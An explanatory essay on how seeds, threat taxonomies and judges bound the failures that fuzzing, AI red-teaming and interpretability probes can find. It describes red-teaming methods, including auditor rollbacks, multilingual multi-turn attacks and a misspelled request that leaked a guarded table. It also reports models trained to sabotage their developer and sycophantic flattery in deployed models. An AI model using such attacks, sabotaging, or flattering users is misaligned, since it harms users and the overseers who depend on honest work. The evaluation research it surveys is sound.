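# How the starting assumptions of an evaluator bound what failures it can find

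## What an evaluator fixes before testing begins

Evaluators test computer programs and AI systems to find failures before users or attackers do. They cannot try every input, because a program that opens image files accepts more different files than any computer could run through, and a language model (a system such as ChatGPT or Claude, which writes text in reply to text) accepts anything a person can type. So before testing begins, evaluators choose which inputs to start from, how to vary them, which failures to suspect, which harms to list, and what will count as a failure. These choices are the *starting assumptions* of a test. They limit which failures the test can find, so a test that finds no failures is evidence only about the kinds it could have found.

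### Four kinds of testing

*Fuzzing* means testing a program with very many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other errors. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that produced streams of random characters. Most fuzzers now begin from a *seed*. In any kind of testing, a seed is an initial input, scenario or instruction from which testers or their tools generate further tests; in fuzzing it is usually a well-formed file, such as a valid image. The fuzzer varies the seed by *mutation*, a rule-based change such as flipping a bit or deleting a block of bytes. Manès and colleagues describe fuzzing as a loop. Until time runs out, the fuzzer picks a seed and settings, generates test inputs, runs the program on them, checks each run for a violation, and updates its stock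 of seeds. The check needs a *judge*, the person, program or model that decides whether an observed result is a failure. Software testers call it an oracle. Early fuzzers simply checked whether the program crashed. The hypothesis in fuzzing is that the program mishandles some malformed input in a way the judge can detect.

Testers often give the seeds little thought. In *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing*, Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues reviewed 28 fuzzing papers published since 2018 and found that eight started from an empty file and three did not mention their seeds. Their experiments, which took over 33 years of processor time, showed that results vary significantly with the seeds.

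*Red-teaming* means trying to make a system behave badly to find its faults. The name comes from war games. The Prussian army's Kriegsspiel of 1812 used red pieces for the enemy, and in Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that the practice began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, and that in AI it has narrowed to searching for flaws in individual models.

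When people do the red-teaming, the seed is the instruction they receive. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods, with instructions ranging from a bare request to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk area with its own subcategories. A detailed instruction contains a *threat taxonomy*, the list of harms or failure categories that an evaluation sets out to test. According to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), every benchmark (a standard set of test items) fixes such a list, along with the attack types and contexts it covers. Evaluators do not always write the list themselves. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes practitioners who reused published datasets and adopted their definitions of harm; one of them developed new methods on BeaverTails,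 a collection of malicious questions in 14 categories. The hypothesis is that the model will produce one of the listed harms. Red-teamers vary their inputs by rewording a request or trying another approach, and a person or a second model judges the replies.

Software can take over all of these roles. Petri, a tool originally developed at Anthropic, works from short written scenarios called seeds. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, lists more than 170 built-in seeds. An "auditor" model invents a user from a one-paragraph seed and holds a conversation with the model under test. When it meets resistance, it rolls the conversation back and tries something else. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, including flattery. Anthropic has used Petri to help assess each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

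A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that a stated threat scenario requires. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) describe five steps, in order: naming the decision that the result will inform, describing the threat, narrowing it to concrete scenarios, picking the capabilities that would make the critical difference to an attacker, and setting the level at which each becomes dangerous. In the running example, a decision maker wants to know whether a model would let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure, and is worried only about insiders. Because insiders already know something about the target, the evaluator skips external reconnaissance (researching a target from outside) and tests whether the model can move between machines on the network undetected by standard security software.

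Here the seeds are the tasks, the hypothesis is the insider threat, and the evaluator varies the inputs by setting tasks of different difficulty. The judge compares the model's performance with the threshold. The reasoning is sound given the insider assumption, but it also means the finished set of tests cannot show whether a model is excellent at reconnaissance.

*Interpretability methods* examine a model's internals instead of its output. A common tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) to detect one labelled property. To build a probe for lying, researchers collect texts in which the model lies and texts in which it tells the truth, record the activations for both, and train the classifier to separate them. The labelled texts serve as the seeds. The hypothesis is that lying leaves a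 common pattern in the activations and that the labels pick it out. Researchers vary the input by running new texts through the model, and the probe is the judge, with a cutoff they set for raising an alarm. A probe for lying will miss a fault that nobody labelled unless that fault produces a similar pattern.

### What a test can reach

A test finds a failure only if two things happen: an input triggers the failure, and the judge recognises it. Let *t* be the chance that a single test triggers the failure, and *r* the chance that the judge recognises it once it has occurred. The chance that a single test finds the failure is then

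p = t × r

Even a perfect judge cannot detect a failure that the tests never trigger, and testers will record a pass every time they trigger a failure that the judge cannot recognise. The *reachable failure space* of a test procedure is the set of failures that it has a realistic chance of both triggering and recognising within its budget.

In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022) planted 141,278 small faults in seven programs, for example by turning a "less than" into a "greater than or equal to", and ran four popular fuzzers on them. The best fuzzer, AFL++, ran the code containing 30.9% of the faults and detected 28.3% of those, or 8.8% of all the faults. Even with a perfect way to recognize failures, AFL++ could not have detected more than 30.9% of the faults, because it never ran the code containing the rest.

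Görz and colleagues also tested AFL++ with AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to a program that report illegal uses of memory, including many that would not cause a crash. With it, AFL++ detected 34.2% of the faults whose code it ran, but only 9.1% of all faults. These figures imply that the share of faults it reached had dropped to about 27%, probably because the extra checks slow every run, and this drop offset most of the gain in detection. Some undetected faults are harmless, since a planted fault may leave the program's behaviour unchanged, and earlier studies put the share of such faults at 10% to 23%. But when Görz and colleagues examined undetected faults by hand, they found that a majority did change what the program does. Few of these would ever have caused a crash, so an evaluator that checks only for crashes would miss most of them, even if the program returned wrong answers.

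An evaluator can miss a real failure because its test inputs never trigger it or because its judge doesn't detect it. Ormandy (2021), of Google's security team Project Zero, reported a memory bug in NSS, the cryptographic library behind the Firefox browser. It was a textbook buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of the space set aside for data). AddressSanitizer, the judge in this case, detects such overflows easily, but no test input had triggered this one.

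A 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that it had no deployment evaluation tracking sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They had probably noticed part of the failure, but sycophancy was not an explicit item in their testing, and an impression like theirs does not show up as a failed test. Even an audit that explicitly looks for a failure can miss it when the evidence is in its own transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage their developer's work. The automated audit on its own exposed only one of them, although its transcripts held clear evidence against all three,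 and a human reader caught the other two.

### Hard and soft limits

A failure can lie outside the reachable space because no sequence of allowed changes leads to it from the seeds (a *hard limit*), or because such a sequence exists but is too improbable to find within the budget (a *soft limit*).

dav1d, a widely used program for decoding video, gives a clean example of a hard limit. Galloway (2024), a security engineer at Google, read through the code of its fuzzer and noticed that one setting, which controls whether the decoder outputs invisible frames, is always zero. If a bug needs any other value there, the fuzzer will not find it this year or in a thousand years. The fuzzer also had a cap on the size of the picture, 4096 by 4096, and looking into that cap led Galloway to a real vulnerability, an integer overflow (a number growing too large for the memory allotted to it). The clue was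 in the settings of the test. No quantity of clean results would have pointed to it. And "hard" says nothing about the cost of a remedy, since an evaluator who notices a fixed setting can often just change it.

Soft limits are a matter of arithmetic. If each test has a chance *p* of finding the failure, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one hit in *n* tests is

1 - (1 - p)^n

The term (1 - p)^n is the chance that all *n* tests miss. The first hit takes 1/*p* tests on average. When *p* is small, the chance of at least one hit is about 63% after 1/*p* tests, and it takes roughly 3/*p* tests to reach 95%. Under a hard limit, *p* is zero, so the chance of a hit is zero for every *n*. Statisticians can also use the formula to calculate an upper bound on *p* from a series of tests with no hits.

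Suppose a program reads on only if a file starts with a particular 4-byte marker, such as the one in Linux executables (the number 127 followed by the letters E, L and F). Assume a perfect judge and a fuzzer that guesses at random. A byte can take 256 values, so each guess has one chance in 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, of matching the marker. At 1,000 tests a second, the average wait is about 50 days. The chance of success is only 2% after the first day, and it takes about 150 days to reach 95%.

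If the marker is 8 bytes long, as it is in PNG image files, the average wait becomes about 585 million years. A million times more computing power cuts that to 585 years. But a tester who starts from one valid PNG file passes the check with the first test, and most small mutations elsewhere in the file leave the marker unchanged. Starting from that file makes every bug behind the marker check possibly reachable instead of practically unreachable.

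The arithmetic holds only if the guesses are independent. A fuzzer that gets feedback on each correct byte could assemble the 4-byte marker in about a thousand tests. A greyscale image used as a seed gets the fuzzer past the marker, but the code that handles colour may still be hard to reach. In guidance that Herrera and colleagues quote, the developers of Firefox similarly warn that a fuzzer has to do more work to reach parts of a program that the samples do not cover.

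In red-teaming, the wording of the instruction can change *p*. Feffer and colleagues had one attacking model follow 45 versions of real instructions against five target models, with everything else held fixed. Changing the kind of harm named in the instruction shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. For one well-guarded target, GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instruction named physical harm in general and 5.1% when it named a narrower category, apparently because the narrower wording set off more refusals. If the attacks are independent, the formula gives a 95% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts under the broad instruction and a 65% chance under the narrower one. A team with a small budget could therefore judge the same model differently depending on how the instruction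 was worded.

### The same limits in conversation

Many tests of language models send one message and judge the one reply. These tests cannot detect a harm that appears only after several exchanges, even if the evaluator tries a million different opening messages.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected cases of this kind from real use. They wrote a code of conduct for chatbots, with rules against flattering users, claiming human experiences or offering to replace human company, and searched a public archive of ChatGPT conversations for breaches. They found 229 conversations of two to five turns in which the first breach came after the first reply, so a test that stopped at the first reply would have passed all of them.

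They then ran 16 models through these conversations. The model with the fewest breaches, Grok-4.7, broke at least one rule in 39% of them, against 32% for single opening messages. Part of the rise is because more replies give a model more chances to break a rule. The models ranked in largely the same order as on opening messages, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean an identical order). Claude-Opus-4.7 and Claude-Opus-4.6 dropped the most, from fifth and sixth on opening messages to 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often there. So one-message tests gave a fair idea of how most of the models compare, but they ranked these two too favourably and could not detect breaches that came later in a conversation.

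Allowing longer conversations raises the limit but doesn't remove it. This part of EUDAIMONIA allowed at most five turns, and Petri stops at 30 by default. At that setting, a failure that needs 40 turns is beyond a hard limit. One that needs 20 is beyond only a soft limit, because Petri can reach it if the auditor model steers the conversation there. Some risks don't fit in a single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes signs of harmful intent that are spread over separate conversations, where the later one may look harmless by itself. The problem grows with models that work unattended for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that one such model, in limited internal use, behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. The company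 paused access and wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen.

Nobody in this field disputes that an evaluator's starting assumptions set some limit on the failures testing can find. There are five views on how far testing can find failures that nobody had in mind when they chose the seeds, the hypotheses and the judge, and on what evaluators should start from to find more.

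## The view that a test finds only what its designers put within reach

In several recent studies, automated attackers found more faults in language models than human red-teamers did, and at lower cost. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Madhava Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, accepts these results but rejects the conclusion some readers drew, that companies could soon do without the humans. Each study used a benchmark, and Gaikwad calls everything a benchmark covers its *threat model*. The studies measure how well an attacker searches inside the threat model, not what the threat model leaves out.

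### Three claims

Gaikwad first claims that "the threat model carries the fingerprint of whoever built it". Gaikwad says this currently means the English language, US and UK law, and Western assumptions about institutions.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, by Adriana Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, shows how this happens through interviews with 22 practitioners who build red-teaming datasets, all with a background in computer science. One team building a dataset about social stigmas gathered candidate stigmas from papers and from people it asked, then kept only those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. Another practitioner concentrated on illegal activity because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. A third kept only prompts whose replies an automated classifier marked as harmful, so the dataset excluded any harm the classifier could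 not recognise. This practitioner considered the dataset representative because it covered every category in a published taxonomy.

None of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. That may partly reflect the sample, since they recruited people behind public datasets and only three came from industry. But Feffer and colleagues' catalogue of past red-teaming exercises includes at least nine manual ones with domain experts.

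Designers also reuse harm lists from earlier tools. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a method for testing AI agents (models that act through software tools), uses a list that draws on four earlier sources. If all four omit a harm, the new list will omit it too unless somebody adds it. *CART* (2026), another automated red-teaming system, tests 12 risk categories by default.

The second claim is that a test built from a specification "rarely surfaces harms the specification left out". Some of the best evidence for it comes from *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper that sorted about 15,000 conversations into 20 topics. Some of the conversations came from three red-teaming campaigns, run by Anthropic, by Google DeepMind and at the hacker conference DEF CON. Ordinary users had flagged the rest because a model behaved in an undesired way. Advice and recommendations made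 up 30% of the flagged conversations and less than 1% of the red-teaming ones. Software and image analysis made up 13% of the flagged conversations, but only 12 of the 11,626 red-teaming conversations.

DeepMind's instructions to testers stressed hate speech and stereotypes, and the testers' conversations were mostly about gender, race and medicine. The other two campaigns gave more open instructions, but their testers also concentrated on a few topics: crime and sexually explicit fiction at Anthropic, and passwords, personal data and how the model was trained at DEF CON. Leaving testers free to choose did not spread them over more topics, probably because they arrived with their own ideas of what to test.

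These figures show that three separate campaigns barely touched subjects that account for over two-fifths of users' complaints. They don't prove that the campaigns missed serious harms, since users may flag a reply because it is useless, and refusals were a common topic among the flagged conversations. The DeepMind testers also could not upload documents, as real users often can.

Gaikwad's third and strongest claim is that "automation cannot close the gap from inside the specification". Automated methods reword prompts, optimise them, and search known categories of harm. On Gaikwad's account, they do not identify missing categories, because noticing one usually takes familiarity with a place where that harm occurs. Someone who has never heard a local euphemism for an ethnic group will not think to test for it, and a translated English prompt will not contain it.

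Many current tools find only what their designers put within reach. SURF, the search tool in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), starts from a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user without good reason, and then finds varied examples of it, so someone has to suspect the failure first. The same paper notes that companies typically encounter the full range of their models' failures only after release.

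### Two scores instead of one

Gaikwad proposes scoring evaluators separately on search efficiency, which is how well they find failures inside a stated threat model, and threat-model expansion, which is how fast they identify categories of harm that nobody had catalogued. Gaikwad would also require benchmark publishers to state which languages, jurisdictions and settings they leave out.

The best-known result in favour of automation measures only search efficiency. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attack attempts on Crucible, a site where users try to break language models' defences. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used scripts and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand. In more than half of the scripted cases the user also worked by hand, so "automated" is a loose label. Users also chose when to write a script,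 so the gap may partly reflect their skill and persistence.

More important for Gaikwad's argument, every challenge had a fixed target. The site's operators hid a secret string, called a flag, and software checked whether the user had obtained it. In one challenge, the model had to keep a database table named "concessions" private. After failing 613 times, a script requested "confessions", and the model printed the private table along with a statement that the request was not permitted. The misspelling was a surprising attack that few people would have kept going long enough to find, but the resulting harm was the one the operators had set up.

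The gap between the two scores is even clearer in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), a study of how rewording a question can make a model get it wrong. The researchers already knew six families of harmful rewording. They then searched for harmful rewordings of 241 exam questions that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had answered correctly, without giving the generator the six families. They guided the search with a score based on the model's internal activity, which they had fitted to earlier failures. The score helped pick out individual rewordings that caused errors, but the search found no new reusable family. This is a single experiment, and a score fitted to old failures may well favour similar ones.

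If the two scores are separate, two sets of studies that seem to conflict can both be right. Automated attackers are better than people at searching a fixed list, while evaluators from under-represented places add to the list and so catch failures that automation misses.

Gaikwad cites STAR for the idea that evaluators catch the failures their own background prepares them to expect, but the evidence is narrower than that. In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues had half of the attacks on a given demographic group come from members of that group and half from outsiders, and found no significant difference in how often the attacks succeeded. However, raters from the targeted group marked 50% of the hate-speech conversations as breaking the rules, against 41% for other raters. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be chance. So the raters' background affected *r*, the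 chance of recognising a failure, but the attackers' background had no clear effect on *t*, the chance of triggering one. Because the instructions told every attacker which group to target, the experiment could not show whether members of a group would think of targets that others overlook, which a score for expansion would need to measure.

Such a score also needs a rule for deciding when two harms belong to the same category. Otherwise an evaluator could raise the score by splitting one harm into ten. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that red-teamers don't have a standard definition of success. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a workable rule by defining a failure mode as all the incidents that the same concrete guardrail would detect or prevent. Under that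 rule, an insult in English and its Hindi translation are one failure mode if a single filter stops both, and two if the Hindi version needs its own filter.

### Cash machines

Gaikwad supports the argument with cases from older fields, starting with bank fraud. Anderson (1993), in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, surveyed how thieves stole money through cash machines. Hundreds of customers were suing British banks over withdrawals they denied making, and their side had hired Anderson as an expert. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements and searched the literature.

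The designers of these systems had assumed that attackers would have the skills of a government signals agency, and that banks would either know how to install the equipment securely or hire someone who did. So they put their effort into encryption that kept customers' PINs secret. The thieves mostly ignored the encryption:

- A bank clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank did not believe the customer, and the theft came to light only because the clerk confessed.
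- Two men stood in queues, watched people type their PINs, and picked up discarded receipts. The receipts showed the full account number, which they copied onto blank cards.
- One make of machine paid out ten banknotes when anyone typed a certain 14-digit test sequence. A bank printed the sequence in its branch manual, and three years later the losses began.

Anderson also listed the technical weaknesses that had most worried the equipment makers. Only two of these had led to losses, and he thought both could equally count as implementation mistakes. His survey was not a random sample, and he was working for one side of a lawsuit. Still, a threat model that left out clerks, receipts and branch manuals clearly missed a lot.

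English banks also had a bad rule for recognising fraud. They argued that a security fault would produce disputed withdrawals scattered across the country, so when the withdrawals clustered near customers' homes and workplaces, the banks blamed careless customers. But thefts by bank staff also tend to show up at machines near the victim's home, so each of these thefts made the banks more confident that their systems were sound.

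Gaikwad's explanation is that the evaluators were mathematicians, so they looked for mathematical attacks. Anderson instead blames a lack of feedback. After an air crash, investigators publish what went wrong and pilots learn from it, whereas banks and governments kept their failures secret. He also thinks that companies adopted military assumptions without much thought when they hired cryptographers from the government sector. This fits Gaikwad's first claim, since the threat model was shaped by the people who wrote it.

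The remedy may not have had to come from outsiders. Anderson himself had designed cryptographic equipment for the financial sector in the 1980s. His advantage was that he could talk to people who had lost money and people who had stolen it. When he presented some of his results at a workshop, a senior scientist from the US National Security Agency said the agency was better informed about threats than civilian experts, but no cleverer.

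Gaikwad also points to two kinds of attack that cryptographers discovered later. Side-channel attacks recover a secret key from how long a computation takes or how much current it draws, and fault injection breaks a system by causing hardware errors. Gaikwad says both came from outside the original community. But the papers Gaikwad cites appeared in 1996 and 1997 at CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT, the field's leading conferences, so the community was probably not closed enough to support the argument.

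### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. According to Gaikwad, manufacturers calibrated the devices mostly on light-skinned people. Doctors can check a reading against the oxygen level in a sample of arterial blood. At the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020, when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Patients with low oxygen that the device missed went on to have worse organ function and were more likely to die in hospital.

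This example is cleaner than the cash machines. The calibration was sound for the people it covered, and repeating it on more people like them would never have exposed the error. But finding the error was not the main obstacle. Researchers had documented it by 2005, and US regulators already required makers of medical devices to report on demographic subgroups, yet fifteen years of knowing about the omission didn't lead to a fix. The later figures came from comparing two measurements that hospitals were already taking, and depended on having a second, independent measurement and someone willing to split the results by race.

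Gaikwad's remedy takes this into account because it relies on institutions as well as discovery. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials. A new guideline then made including women a standing expectation. Gaikwad wants similar rules for AI, requiring a statement of coverage in every benchmark release and a recurring budget for evaluation outside the West. Majumdar and colleagues would go further by bringing in red-teamers before a system exists. Policy experts, ethicists and domain specialists would join technical staff and ask, among other things, whether the problem needs AI.

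### Does "rarely" become "cannot"?

Gaikwad's claims get progressively stronger. Gaikwad first says that tests "rarely" reveal what their specification omits, then that automation "cannot" close the gap, and finally that the new attacks in cryptography were "not reachable" however hard anyone searched. Unlike "cannot," "rarely" allows exceptions, and the evidence for the two claims is quite different.

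The hard limit does hold, almost by definition, for a tool that scores replies only against a fixed list. A reply that is harmful in some unlisted way earns no score, so nothing guides the search towards it. The limit comes from the list rather than from automation, so human testers with a fixed list face it too, although they sometimes notice other problems anyway, as OpenAI's testers did when GPT-4o's behaviour seemed slightly off.

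Some automated systems can already change their own list of risks. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one called VERA. Starting from broad search terms, a language model reads research papers and sorts what it finds into taxonomies of risks, attack methods and settings. It can create, update, merge or delete categories, and it chooses what to search for next by looking for unfamiliar terms and branches with few entries. The published test set covers 124 risk categories.

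Taken literally, this contradicts the claim that automation can't notice a missing entry. But VERA creates a category only when at least five separate papers or attack scenarios support it, so it will miss a harm that researchers have not yet described or that appears in only one report from one country. It also drops any test whose result a program cannot check from observable effects. VERA is therefore limited by the published literature instead of by one team's list. The literature covers much more, but it probably also leans towards English and computer science. Feng and colleagues suggest that the same method could read databases of newly disclosed vulnerabilities, which would let it pick up some threats sooner.

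*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* uses a language model to read the raw record of each session and name every distinct failure in it. A second step merges names that mean the same thing. The model can therefore come up with categories that nobody gave it, but it can name only failures that occurred in those sessions and that it recognises as failures.

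Other systems widen only part of the threat model. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which Gaikwad cites among the successes of automation, can add new attack methods and write its own test cases, but it bases those test cases on broad risk categories it already has.

Gaikwad cites *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) to support the second claim, but it is an awkward source. The failures it reports did lie outside what an English benchmark covers, but an automated tool found them. The tool takes a few opening messages, generates more, and carries on hostile conversations in many languages. Its attacks succeeded up to 195% more often than single messages in English, a figure that combines the effects of changing the language and lengthening the conversation.

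People decided to vary the language, and the tool could then work through one language after another. A machine can easily add Yoruba to a list of languages. Identifying that language matters in the first place is harder, and so is recognising a harm that exists only in one community and disappears in translation. Gaikwad's third claim is much more plausible for these harder cases, though even there "rarely, so far" fits the evidence better than "cannot".

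### What would count against the view

Gaikwad names three results that would refute parts of the argument. The third claim would fail if an automated attacker, confined to an English-centred taxonomy, found harms specific to non-Western settings as often as evaluators native to those settings. This is the right comparison, but the word "confined" makes the claim too hard to refute. A system like VERA is not confined to its first list, so Gaikwad could set aside even a very good result from it. A fairer test would let the automated system revise its list freely, give it and the native evaluators equal budgets, and have people from the setting judge both sets of findings without knowing their source.

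The premise that omissions follow a pattern would be false if the harms that English benchmarks miss were spread at random across languages and jurisdictions. Gaikwad ran a small experiment in six languages as a first test of this. But a pattern would not show that the benchmarks' designers caused it, because models are also trained on less text in some languages, and that alone could make them less safe there.

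The main objection to the whole argument is that developers can fix missed harms after release. Users report an incident, the developer adds it to the list, and the next model is safer. Gaikwad agrees that this partly works, but argues that it depends on who can report an incident, in what language and to whom. Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. Gaikwad's answer would fail if reporting turned out to have no such skew and developers dealt with harms in other languages as quickly as those in English.

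Anderson's survey supports Gaikwad better on this point than on the background of evaluators. US rules made banks refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. False claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year, and the rules encouraged banks to develop better security. When customers of British banks complained, the banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives must have robbed them. With no central record of the complaints, nobody could properly track the pattern of fraud.

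## The view that a guided search can leave its starting point

Gaikwad argues that what testers start with largely determines what they find. Many people who build automated testing tools disagree, at least about seeds, the inputs a search starts from. Their tools use the result of each test to choose the next one, so after enough rounds the search can reach inputs that look nothing like the seed and that no tester would have written.

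The best-known demonstration comes from AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a fuzzer released in 2013 and later developed into AFL++, which performed best in Görz and colleagues' experiment. AFL's creator, Michal Zalewski, used it to test a program that opens JPEG images, starting from a text file containing the word "hello". He gave AFL no information about the JPEG format. After about six hours on an eight-core computer, it produced a valid JPEG, a blank grey image 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. Zalewski (2014) reported the result in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* and was surprised that the experiment worked.

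### How the loop works

AFL is a *coverage-guided* fuzzer. Coverage is the share of some chosen set that the tests have touched, and here the set is the program's code. Before testing starts, the tester adds small recording instructions at each branch of the program, which show the fuzzer which code every input runs. The fuzzer then follows a loop that Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury set out as an algorithm in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (2016):

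1. Pick a seed from the queue.
2. Mutate it.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the program crashes, save the input as a finding. If the input ran code in a way that no earlier input did, add it to the queue as a new seed. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 1.

A blind fuzzer does all of this except add to the queue. AFL's rule for what counts as new is fairly fine-grained. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, which preserves AFL's original design notes, explains that AFL keeps an input if the program jumps between two blocks of code that it had never run in that order, or if it repeats a known jump noticeably more often (twice instead of once, for example, but not 48 times instead of 47).

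In the JPEG experiment, the first useful mutation changed the "h" of "hello" to the byte that begins every JPEG file. The program still rejected the file but ran slightly different code first, so AFL kept the file. A mutation of that file then got the second byte right. After several hundred generations and several hundred million runs, AFL had a complete image. It then used that image as a seed too, and soon produced many other kinds of JPEG.

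### A thousand tests instead of four billion

The 4-byte marker at the start of Linux executables, which a blind fuzzer running 1,000 tests a second needs about 50 days on average to guess, shows why this works. Suppose the program checks the marker one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. Each correct byte makes the program run a little more code, so the fuzzer keeps it and only has to find the next one. If the fuzzer tries all 256 values in each position in turn, it needs at most

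4 × 256 = 1,024 tests

or about a second. A fuzzer that picks both the position and the value at random is slower. It has one chance in four of picking the right position and one in 256 of picking the right value, so it needs 1,024 tests on average for each byte and 4,096 for all four. Böhme and colleagues get the same figure for a toy program that crashes on the word "bad!". Even this slower version needs about a million times fewer tests than blind guessing.

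Each extra byte in the marker multiplies the blind fuzzer's work by 256 but adds at most 256 tests to the systematic search. The systematic search would find an 8-byte marker in about two seconds, while blind guessing would take 585 million years.

This depends on the program taking a different route when an input is partly correct. *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a chapter of course notes on software testing, rewrites the toy program so that it compares all four bytes in a single step. The program can then take only two routes, one for the right word and one for everything else. An input with three correct bytes takes the same route as an input with none, so the guided fuzzer does no better than a blind one. Zalewski conceded the same point. He expected AFL to have less success generating PNG files than JPEGs, and wrote that it would need a better starting point than "hello" for PNGs.

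Programmers have since found ways to create the missing feedback. In 2016, *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* introduced a tool that rewrites such comparisons before testing. AFL++ now includes it as an option, which splits a comparison of two, four or eight bytes into a chain of single-byte ones, according to the documentation, *laf-intel instrumentation*. Other fuzzers track which values the program compares and copy the expected value into the input. Either remedy lets the tester keep a poor seed, but someone first has to notice that the search is stuck.

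### How much feedback makes up for a poor seed

*Technical Details* reports a comparison on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of edits to a text file. The seed was a dummy text file that made the program run 156 blocks of its code. Blind fuzzing, given roughly as many rounds as the guided runs, raised this to 228 blocks, while AFL reached 1,765. The best input from the blind run contained the first four bytes of a valid list of edits, whereas AFL had built a list with four sections.

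In a second comparison, the seed was a valid list of edits, and both fuzzers could use only simple, fixed mutations. The blind fuzzer reached 1,101 blocks and AFL reached 1,452. Feedback therefore increased the code reached by about a third with the good seed, compared with a factor of almost eight with the poor one. The exact ratios don't mean much, because the mutations differed between the comparisons as well as the seeds, and the developer ran the tests on only one program. Still, one would expect feedback to help less with a valid seed, which already reaches much of the code that feedback would otherwise help the fuzzer find.

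According to the same notes, the fuzzer also has to keep many inputs. Some earlier tools kept a single test case and tried to improve its coverage, which did little better than blind fuzzing in AFL's tests. *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, a study that tested AFL's design choices separately, likewise found that a quality score alone did not help and that keeping whatever is new remained the best rule. The half-finished JPEG header suggests why. By most measures, a file with one correct byte is as useless as "hello", so a search that kept only its best file could easily have discarded it.

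A guided search can even produce files in a different format from its seed. In a 2016 article for USENIX, a computer systems association, Gutmann described running AFL on his own security software, starting from a key file in the PKCS #15 format. He later found himself stepping through the code for PGP keyrings, which have a completely different format, because AFL had turned the PKCS #15 file into a meaningless but syntactically valid keyring. A tester who wanted to test only the PKCS #15 code would have tested the PGP code as well.

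Leaving the seed behind does not always improve a search. Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a small tool that reads program files. About 30% of the paths through the program received only one test each, while another 10% received between 1,000 and 100,000 each. The heavily tested paths were often those that reject invalid files. A few mutations are enough to make a valid file invalid, and most further mutations of that file are invalid too. Böhme and colleagues say the search then "forgets" its seed, including whatever made the seed useful.

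Their remedy, AFLFast, spends little effort on a new seed at first, increases that effort each time the seed is chosen again, and favours seeds whose paths have had few tests. In 24 hours it exposed three vulnerabilities that AFL had missed in eight runs of the same length, and it found six others about seven times faster than AFL did. But AFLFast uses the same mutations as AFL, and Böhme and colleagues say that it can expose only the vulnerabilities that AFL can.

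Feedback therefore helps mainly with soft limits. It would not have changed the setting that Galloway found fixed at zero in dav1d's fuzzer, because the fuzzer had no mutation that could alter it. Feedback also doesn't change what counts as a failure, so AFL still misses wrong answers that don't crash the program. Herrera and colleagues' experiments showed that seeds still matter in practice.

### Archives of attacks on language models

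A language model runs essentially the same calculations whatever the prompt says, so a search for failures can't be guided by whether a prompt reaches new code. Whoever designs the search has to decide what else counts as "new".

One family of methods uses *quality-diversity search*, a technique from evolutionary computing that aims to collect many good solutions that differ from one another. The classic algorithm, MAP-Elites (2015), divides the possible solutions into a grid of cells and keeps the best one found for each cell. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied this to attacks on language models, and *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) built on it.

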